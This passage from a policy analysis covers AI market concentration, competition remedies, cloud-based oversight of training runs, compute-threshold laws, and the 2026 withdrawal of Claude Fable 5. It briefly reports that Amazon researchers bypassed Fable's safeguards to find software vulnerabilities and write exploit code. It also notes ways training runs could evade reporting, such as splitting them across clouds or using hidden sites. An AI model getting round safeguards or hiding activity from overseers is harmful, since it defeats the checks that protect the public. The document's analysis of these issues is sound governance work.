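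The CMA's board did not follow the recommendation. According to Tech Policy Press, in March 2026 it accepted non-binding commitments from Amazon and Microsoft to cut fees for moving data out of their clouds and make their services work better with others. Slaughter and May's *Competition and Regulatory Newsletter* lists the speed of technological change and the government's focus on growth among the reasons. In October the CMA said both companies could do more, according to Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (2026).

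The CMA is instead pursuing Microsoft's business software, where its *Proposed decision* (2026) would give the company strategic market status. A final decision is due by 13 February 2027. The case could still affect AI labs. *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the CMA is also looking at how Microsoft bundles its products and at rivals to Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant.

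In China's best-known case in this industry, the State Administration for Market Regulation said in September 2025, after a preliminary investigation, that the chipmaker Nvidia had violated the country's antimonopoly law. The case concerns Nvidia's purchase of the network equipment maker Mellanox, which the regulator approved in 2020 on condition that Nvidia supply Chinese customers on fair terms. American export controls restrict what Nvidia can sell in China, so competition law can do little about the chip shortage there.

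The OECD's 2026 policy brief supports focusing on cloud companies first. It says structural risks across the industry are likely to intensify, despite the signs of competition among AI models. Cloud companies could offer preferential prices, bundle AI with other services, or use their position to win neighbouring markets. Labs could give selected companies early access to their best models, which would help large firms in fields such as cybersecurity and finance. Security concerns could also push customers towards companies that sell AI and security together.

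### What each remedy would change

| Remedy | What it would change | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Easier switching between clouds | Businesses could move their data and software, or use several clouds at once | Doesn't release a lab from its minimum payments |
| Non-discrimination rules | A lab couldn't cut off or slow down a customer for competing with it | A regulator has to decide which differences in treatment are fair |
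| Limits on partnerships | Investors couldn't demand exclusivity or require a lab to use their cloud | Labs might raise less money |
| Separation of cloud and lab | Google Cloud would no longer gain by favouring DeepMind | DeepMind might not stay at the frontier alone |
| Public compute | Universities and newcomers could use chips without a long contract | The government would compete for scarce chips |
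| Utility-style regulation | A regulator would control prices and quality | Products change faster than a regulator can review them |

Easier switching would help ordinary cloud customers most, because transfer fees hardly matter to a lab. At 5 cents per gigabyte, a lab would pay $70 to move the 1.4 terabytes of a model like Kimi K3 and $500,000 to move ten petabytes of training data. Both amounts are tiny compared with the lab's minimum payments.

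Non-discrimination rules deal directly with cases like Windsurf's. Ramzanali and Wheeler want to bar labs from unjust discrimination in price, speed or quality, and from using customers' data to build copycat products. They compare this to the rules that made railways and telephone companies serve everyone on fair terms. It is hard to define "unjust", because a lab has good reasons to offer discounts for large orders, to suspend a customer who is attacking computer systems, or to stop a rival from training on its model's answers. If OpenAI had bought Windsurf, it could have learned a great deal from Claude's output. A workable rule would let the lab protect itself against copying but require it to keep serving an application that accepted the safeguards.

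In the United States, such a rule would probably need a new law. Brookings considers that unlikely in the current political climate, although Ramzanali and Wheeler point out that individual states could act too.

The case for limits on partnerships is weaker than it was in 2024, because OpenAI has since negotiated an end to Microsoft's exclusive rights. Banning new exclusivity terms would still protect labs with less bargaining power, but banning the investments themselves would be riskier, since Google and Amazon have invested or offered to invest $50 billion in Anthropic.

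Separation is the only remedy in the table that would remove Google's motive to favour its own lab, but it could easily reduce competition. Gemini's revenue of about $12 billion a year is less than Alphabet's $16.8 billion budget line for mostly shared AI research, so an independent DeepMind would probably lose money even before it paid to serve customers. If it then stopped developing frontier models, only two of the three leading labs would remain.

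Governments could provide public compute fairly cheaply. Renting 10,000 H100s for a year at October's transaction price would cost about $240 million. That would provide enough compute for one training run of 10²⁶ operations, with some left over, and universities could do a lot of research with it. But it wouldn't create a fourth leading lab, because most of a lab's spending goes on experiments and serving customers. Goldstein and Salib also doubt that a state-run lab could hire the necessary researchers without matching what companies pay. They would support a state-run lab with a specific goal that companies were unlikely to pursue.

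Utility-style regulation would accept that one or a few labs dominate and try to control the consequences. It conflicts with most of the other remedies, which aim to increase competition. Goldstein and Salib consider it the worst option because a regulator would have to decide in advance what a good model looks like, when even leading researchers disagree about how AI will develop. Someone has to try many expensive approaches, most of which will fail, and a regulated monopolist would have little reason to do so.

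### Whether to wait

Goldstein and Salib conclude that governments should do nothing about market power in AI models for now, even if AI turns out to be a natural monopoly. They think the gains from innovation exceed the waste from several labs doing the same work, and they expect followers to keep excess profits short-lived. They favour regulating AI's other dangers through laws designed for that purpose.

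Critics reply that if authorities wait, they may lose the chance to act effectively. In *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, Corrigan (2025) argues that the market is already taking shape and that delay would let large technology companies extend their power across the industry. A richer and more dominant company can also lobby harder against regulation. Corrigan recommends targeted measures to increase competition among compute providers, give model and application developers a fairer chance, and keep distribution channels open.

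Corrigan's main historical example is AT&T, which had a monopoly on long-distance calls in the United States. Its research arm, Bell Labs, invented the answering machine and the speakerphone, but AT&T kept them off the market because it feared they would hurt its business. In 1956 an antitrust settlement made the company license more than 7,800 patents for free, and follow-on innovation outside telecommunications then rose by about 15%. The case shows that delay can do harm, but that a remedy can still work decades late. AI labs also keep some of their best models to themselves, though safety is sometimes a reason.

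Events since May 2025 have only partly supported Corrigan's argument. Corrigan expected power to gather around large incumbents such as Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Those companies have not taken over the market for models, but it has still become very concentrated. Two much younger companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, now earn about 82% of the revenue of the main model developers.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Goldstein and Salib limit their analysis to general-purpose models. They say that the markets for chips and cloud services look substantially more concentrated, and they set aside the effects of one company owning several layers of the supply chain, including foreclosure by cloud companies. The case for leaving labs alone therefore does not extend to Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

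The right time to act also depends on the remedy. Let p be the chance that the leaders will become entrenched without it, B the benefit of having acted early if they would have, and E the cost of having acted if they would not. Acting early is worthwhile if

p > E ÷ (E + B)

Suppose that a rule on switching providers would cost $1 billion if it proved unnecessary and bring a benefit of $9 billion if it was needed. The rule would be justified if the chance of entrenchment was above 10%. If separating Google from DeepMind would cost $30 billion if unnecessary and bring a benefit of $30 billion if needed, the chance would have to be above 50%. These amounts are invented, but they show why authorities can start with cheap, reversible measures before they have enough evidence to justify a break-up.

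### What evidence should trigger action

Authorities already have enough evidence to act on cloud switching. The CMA and the European Commission each investigated and found that customers have trouble leaving AWS and Azure. The evidence on labs so far justifies watching them closely, though several findings would change that.

| Evidence | What it would justify |
|---|---|
| A lab cuts off an application, which then loses much of its business because no other model will do | Non-discrimination rules for labs |
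| The price of the same finished task rises for several quarters while chip rents fall, and customers stay | A full investigation of the labs' market power |
| The best followers fall more than a year behind, up from three to seven months | Stricter limits on mergers and exclusive partnerships |
| Google repeatedly refuses chips to rival labs but supplies similar customers that don't compete with DeepMind | Non-discrimination rules for clouds, and separation if those fail |
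| Well-funded newcomers can't rent a large block of chips for a year at any normal price | Public compute, and limits on how much capacity one lab can reserve |

A single finding could have an innocent explanation. Followers might fall behind because of export controls, or a newcomer might fail to get chips because it was a bad credit risk. Two or more findings together would be much harder to explain away, especially if prices were also rising.

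Most of this evidence is in the companies' records, which the public can't see. The FTC could use its study powers again to ask for data on prices per task, refused requests for capacity and the reasons for each cut-off. If it did so every year, it would notice a change in the market much sooner than if it waited for a rival to complain.

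## Overseeing a few labs through the cloud they depend on

Safety regulators need much of the same private information as competition authorities, and a triopoly might make it easier to get because there would be fewer companies to inspect. A large training run also needs so many chips that the cloud company renting them out must know about it.

### Whether three labs are easier to oversee than ten

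Three labs would be easier to inspect than ten, but that is a weak reason to welcome a triopoly. METR's study of research speed at Anthropic lasted eleven weeks. At that pace, one team could cover three labs in 33 weeks, but ten labs would take it more than two years, and most of the models it examined would be obsolete by the end. A government could solve this by hiring two more teams, which would cost very little compared with what the labs spend.

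The drawbacks of having only a few labs are harder to fix with money. Large labs can resist pressure. Anthropic was worth $965 billion in May 2026, and *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Dario Amodei refused requests to withdraw a model voluntarily. Governments are also the labs' customers. Earlier in 2026, the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Having three good suppliers rather than ten would make it harder for the department to go elsewhere, giving it more reason to pressure a lab that refuses or to overlook faults in a model it needs.

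Regulators may depend on the labs for testing. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised government evaluators early access to its models, help from its staff and "a significant compute allocation". This support makes good tests possible, but it also gives the lab some influence over what the government can test.

Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, argues in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that concentration makes AI less safe because outside researchers can't find mistakes in systems they can't access. One example is an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen Claude's answers for users who seemed to be training competing models. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected. However, ten closed labs could be just as secretive as three, so this is mainly an argument for openness.

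A fault in one model would also affect more people. It would reach a third of all users if three labs had equal shares, and a tenth if ten did. But labs that copy one another's methods can share the same faults, so ten labs may be less independent than they look.

### What a cloud company could see and do

In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim and colleagues proposed that cloud companies keep records for regulators, check what their customers are doing and help enforce the rules. Banks already do something similar when they verify customers and report suspicious payments.

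A cloud company would start by finding out who its customers are and who owns them. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report any who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. That proposal stalled, but the November 2026 export rule has a similar effect for Chinese customers, because exporters need to know whether their chips will serve those customers.

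The cloud company would then report large training runs. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million H100-hours, so finishing it in 90 days (2,160 hours) requires

70,000,000 ÷ 2,160 ≈ 32,400 H100s

Cloud companies bill by the chip and the hour, so they can spot a very large order without reading the customer's data. Network traffic can also help them tell training from inference, because chips training a model exchange data in a steady rhythm, while inference traffic rises and falls with users' requests.

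Regulators can learn much less about a leading lab from its chip-hours. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, enough to supply 70 million chip-hours in 40 hours. A rule based on chip-hours alone would flag OpenAI all year without showing which of its work was training. Reports from cloud companies are therefore most useful for finding a large developer that regulators don't know about, and less useful with three famous labs, because regulators already know whom to ask.

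The last step is cutting off a customer who breaks the rules. A cloud company can close an account quickly, but this would also stop the lab from serving its own customers unless the lab trains its models on separate machines. Microsoft earns enough from OpenAI to have a strong reason to ignore violations, and Google could gain if a regulator shut down one of DeepMind's rivals. A government agency should therefore make the decision, and the cloud company should only carry it out.

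### Where oversight through the cloud fails

Google, Meta and SpaceX run their labs mostly on their own hardware. At the end of 2025, they had about 52% of the compute held by the five leading American labs, so a rule for companies that rent out chips would miss about half of it. Anthropic is also starting to lease data centres directly. A better rule would apply to whoever operates a large cluster of chips, whether or not they rent it out. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI did this by requiring reports on any cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

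A lab could also divide its work between clouds. If it split the 90-day run equally among three suppliers, each would see only 10,800 chips. An agency that received reports from all three could add them up if it recognised that the different company names belonged to the same customer. Slow connections between sites make it harder to split a single run, but labs can easily move experiments and data generation to another cloud.

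Downloadable models are the biggest gap in oversight through the cloud. Moonshot's Kimi K3 needs only two servers with eight H200 chips each to run, and no reporting rule could cover every customer who rents 16 chips. A cloud company can refuse to offer K3 as a product, but it is unlikely to notice a customer running a private copy.

### Laws that count training operations

Three laws use compute thresholds: the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

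| Law | Threshold (operations) | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 10²⁵ | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report incidents | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| California | 10²⁶ | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | January 2026 |
| New York | 10²⁶ | Publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |

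California's and New York's frontier AI laws impose their full set of duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as well as the original training, when it counts the computing power used to train a model.

More efficient training weakens all three thresholds. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take

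10²⁶ ÷ 6 ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵

in a year and about 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two years. By then an equally capable model would be below even the EU's threshold. The EU's line is ten times lower than California's, but at this rate that buys only about 15 months. Some leading models are already under the higher line, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, as Kaplan disclosed.

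How much this matters depends on the purpose of the threshold. It may still cover the labs that reach new abilities first, because they usually train the largest models. It will miss developers who reach the same abilities a year later, even though a model that could help someone attack a power grid is just as dangerous if it was cheap to train. Lowering the threshold every year would keep those developers covered, but it would also cover many small developers with harmless models. The European Commission can avoid this problem by applying the stricter duties to a model below the threshold if it judges the risks to be similar.

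Revenue is a poor substitute for compute. Z.ai's annualized revenue was about $90 million in January 2026, well below $500 million, yet by July the company ranked among the top six on the Intelligence Index.

The federal government has instead chosen to test what models can do. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June, has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models need special attention, using classified tests of their cyberattack skills. Developers can then choose to give the government up to 30 days' access before releasing the model to other trusted partners. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft in May allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14.

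The length of a wait matters commercially because labs recover much of a model's cost in the first few months after release, according to Dean Ball, a former White House adviser quoted in Willison (2026). If followers are four months behind, a 30-day wait uses up a quarter of the leader's head start. Ball adds that nobody would build $100 billion data centres to serve only the hundred or so companies that the government approves.

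Congress has considered going further. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes a House draft from June that would freeze state laws on AI development and require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Such a list can go out of date quickly, as Meta isn't on it but ranked third on the Intelligence Index three months later. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. Their draft would also override state laws.

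### Eighteen days without Fable

The government had already blocked a model that summer without any such law.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected security partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts both models, and Anthropic turns them off for everyone |
| 26 June | Commerce allows more than 100 American organisations to use Mythos 5 |
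| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, imposed the restriction in a letter. Its central passage, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required a licence to supply either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". This covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, but not American citizens or permanent residents. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and it had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It therefore shut both models down completely, although the government had not ordered it to.

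The government's reasons are harder to establish. Lutnick relied on a rule about military intelligence but didn't explain how foreign military agencies might use the models, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* Anthropic says the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", S&P Global (2026) reported.

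Anthropic found that several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same code. If so, withdrawing Fable removed very little danger. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports the administration's claim that the company hadn't taken Amazon's concerns seriously. Two Democrats and two Republicans asked to see the government's tests and to know whether it had judged all models by the same standard, in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026). Outsiders need those answers to tell whether the order was justified.

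Before Commerce lifted the controls, Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

Amazon's role shows how a cloud company can help with oversight. It had skilled researchers and early access to the model, so it could find a weakness that others had missed. But Amazon is also Anthropic's competitor, investor and reseller. These roles give it conflicting incentives, and it loses sales if a model is withdrawn, so there is no need to assume bad faith. A regulator should still repeat a cloud company's tests before acting on the results.

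### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick's order depended on treating access to a model as an export, and the law on this is unsettled. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country, but only if the supplier "releases" the technology. Someone who uses Fable over the internet sees its answers, not its parameters or source code. *Harvard Law Review* points out that BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

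The government's best reply is that foreign labs can train their own models on a model's answers, which is called distillation. But the rules on releases to foreigners in the United States exclude finished programs, even though engineers can work backwards from a finished program to its source code. A customer sued over the order on 23 June.

If giving someone access to a model counts as an export, cloud companies that sell models, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, might have to check the nationality of each person who uses a restricted one, even inside the United States. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the step unprecedented and said it created uncertainty for cloud computing.

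Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The June executive order says that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing, but the process is voluntary mostly in name, because Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

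### How China controls its own labs

China has a more systematic process. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering a generative AI service to the Chinese public. National standards require a model to refuse at least 95% of test questions on prohibited subjects. These rules apply to all public services before launch, while the US Commerce Department sent a private letter to act against one American company after a launch.

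The Chinese system is more predictable, but it mostly controls the content models produce for the public, including political content. It doesn't cover models that aren't offered to the public in China, so a lab could train a dangerous model and use it internally without registering it. Chinese labs also have less protection than American ones if officials treat them unfairly. In the United States, Anthropic's case led to a lawsuit and questions from Congress within two weeks.

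Li (2026), in *AI's new gatekeepers*, describes the US and Chinese governments as both wanting more say over who may use the best models. The US Commerce Department could withdraw Fable because only Anthropic and its cloud partners held the model. Beijing would find such control difficult with open weights, since neither government can recall a model's weights once Moonshot has published them.

### When labs agree to slow down

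Three labs would find it easier than ten to agree on safety measures, but also on measures that hurt their customers. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026).

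Customers might worry that the labs would agree to spend less on development. In the earlier Cournot example, three labs each earned $100 billion a year and spent all of it on development. If they agreed to halve that spending and customers kept paying the same, each would make a profit of $50 billion while models improved more slowly.

The subscribers still have to show an agreement. Since *Twombly* (2007), American courts have required more than evidence that competitors behaved alike. Cases beginning with *Noerr* (1961) generally protect companies that ask the government for regulation, even regulation that would reduce competition. Public calls for a law to slow AI down should therefore be fairly safe, but a private deal to delay models would be much riskier, even with a good motive. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding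 protected public safety.

Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that safety work needn't wait for one. Much useful cooperation probably doesn't need a waiver, because companies can share safety information without selling less or charging more. For example, Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to score jailbreaks, the techniques that get past a model's safeguards. The companies would score each technique on how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to find and use.

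A joint pause would restrict output, so it would need either a waiver or a law requiring it. A law is the better choice because it would also bind labs that hadn't volunteered, and customers could see its terms. Most of the antitrust experts in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Companies can already get such guidance from the Justice Department by describing a planned project and asking whether the department would challenge it.

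### Whether three labs would help the United States and China agree

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

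These steps don't limit what any lab can train. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. Trump's position has also shifted. A week after Xi's visit, he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and instead announced a voluntary accord with six American technology leaders (The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026)). By 10 November, Bessent expected the two countries to share methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

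Having only three leading labs would make incident reporting easier, because each government would need reports from only one or two companies. It would help less with a pause, because followers could catch up. Moonshot was about three months behind the frontier in early December, so it could have caught up during a three-month pause that bound only the top three. A longer pause would have to include the followers in both countries, so the negotiations would again involve most of the companies that a triopoly was supposed to exclude.

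The way the labs are split between the countries could also cause trouble. If two of the three labs were American, a freeze would preserve the American lead, and China would want something in return. The United States would worry more about cheating, because one secret Chinese project could erase its advantage.

Inspectors would also have to look beyond the known labs. The 32,400 H100s needed for a 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations use about 47 megawatts, less than 0.2% of the 30 gigawatts of capacity that Dylan Patel expects the world to add in 2026. A site that size could easily pass for an ordinary data centre. A run ten times as large would need about 470 megawatts, which is much harder to hide from satellites and electricity companies. Governments could verify a limit of 10²⁷ operations more easily than one of 10²⁶, but the higher limit would allow far more capable models. If training efficiency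 improved sixfold each year, a hidden 47-megawatt site could also train a model that capable in about 15 months.
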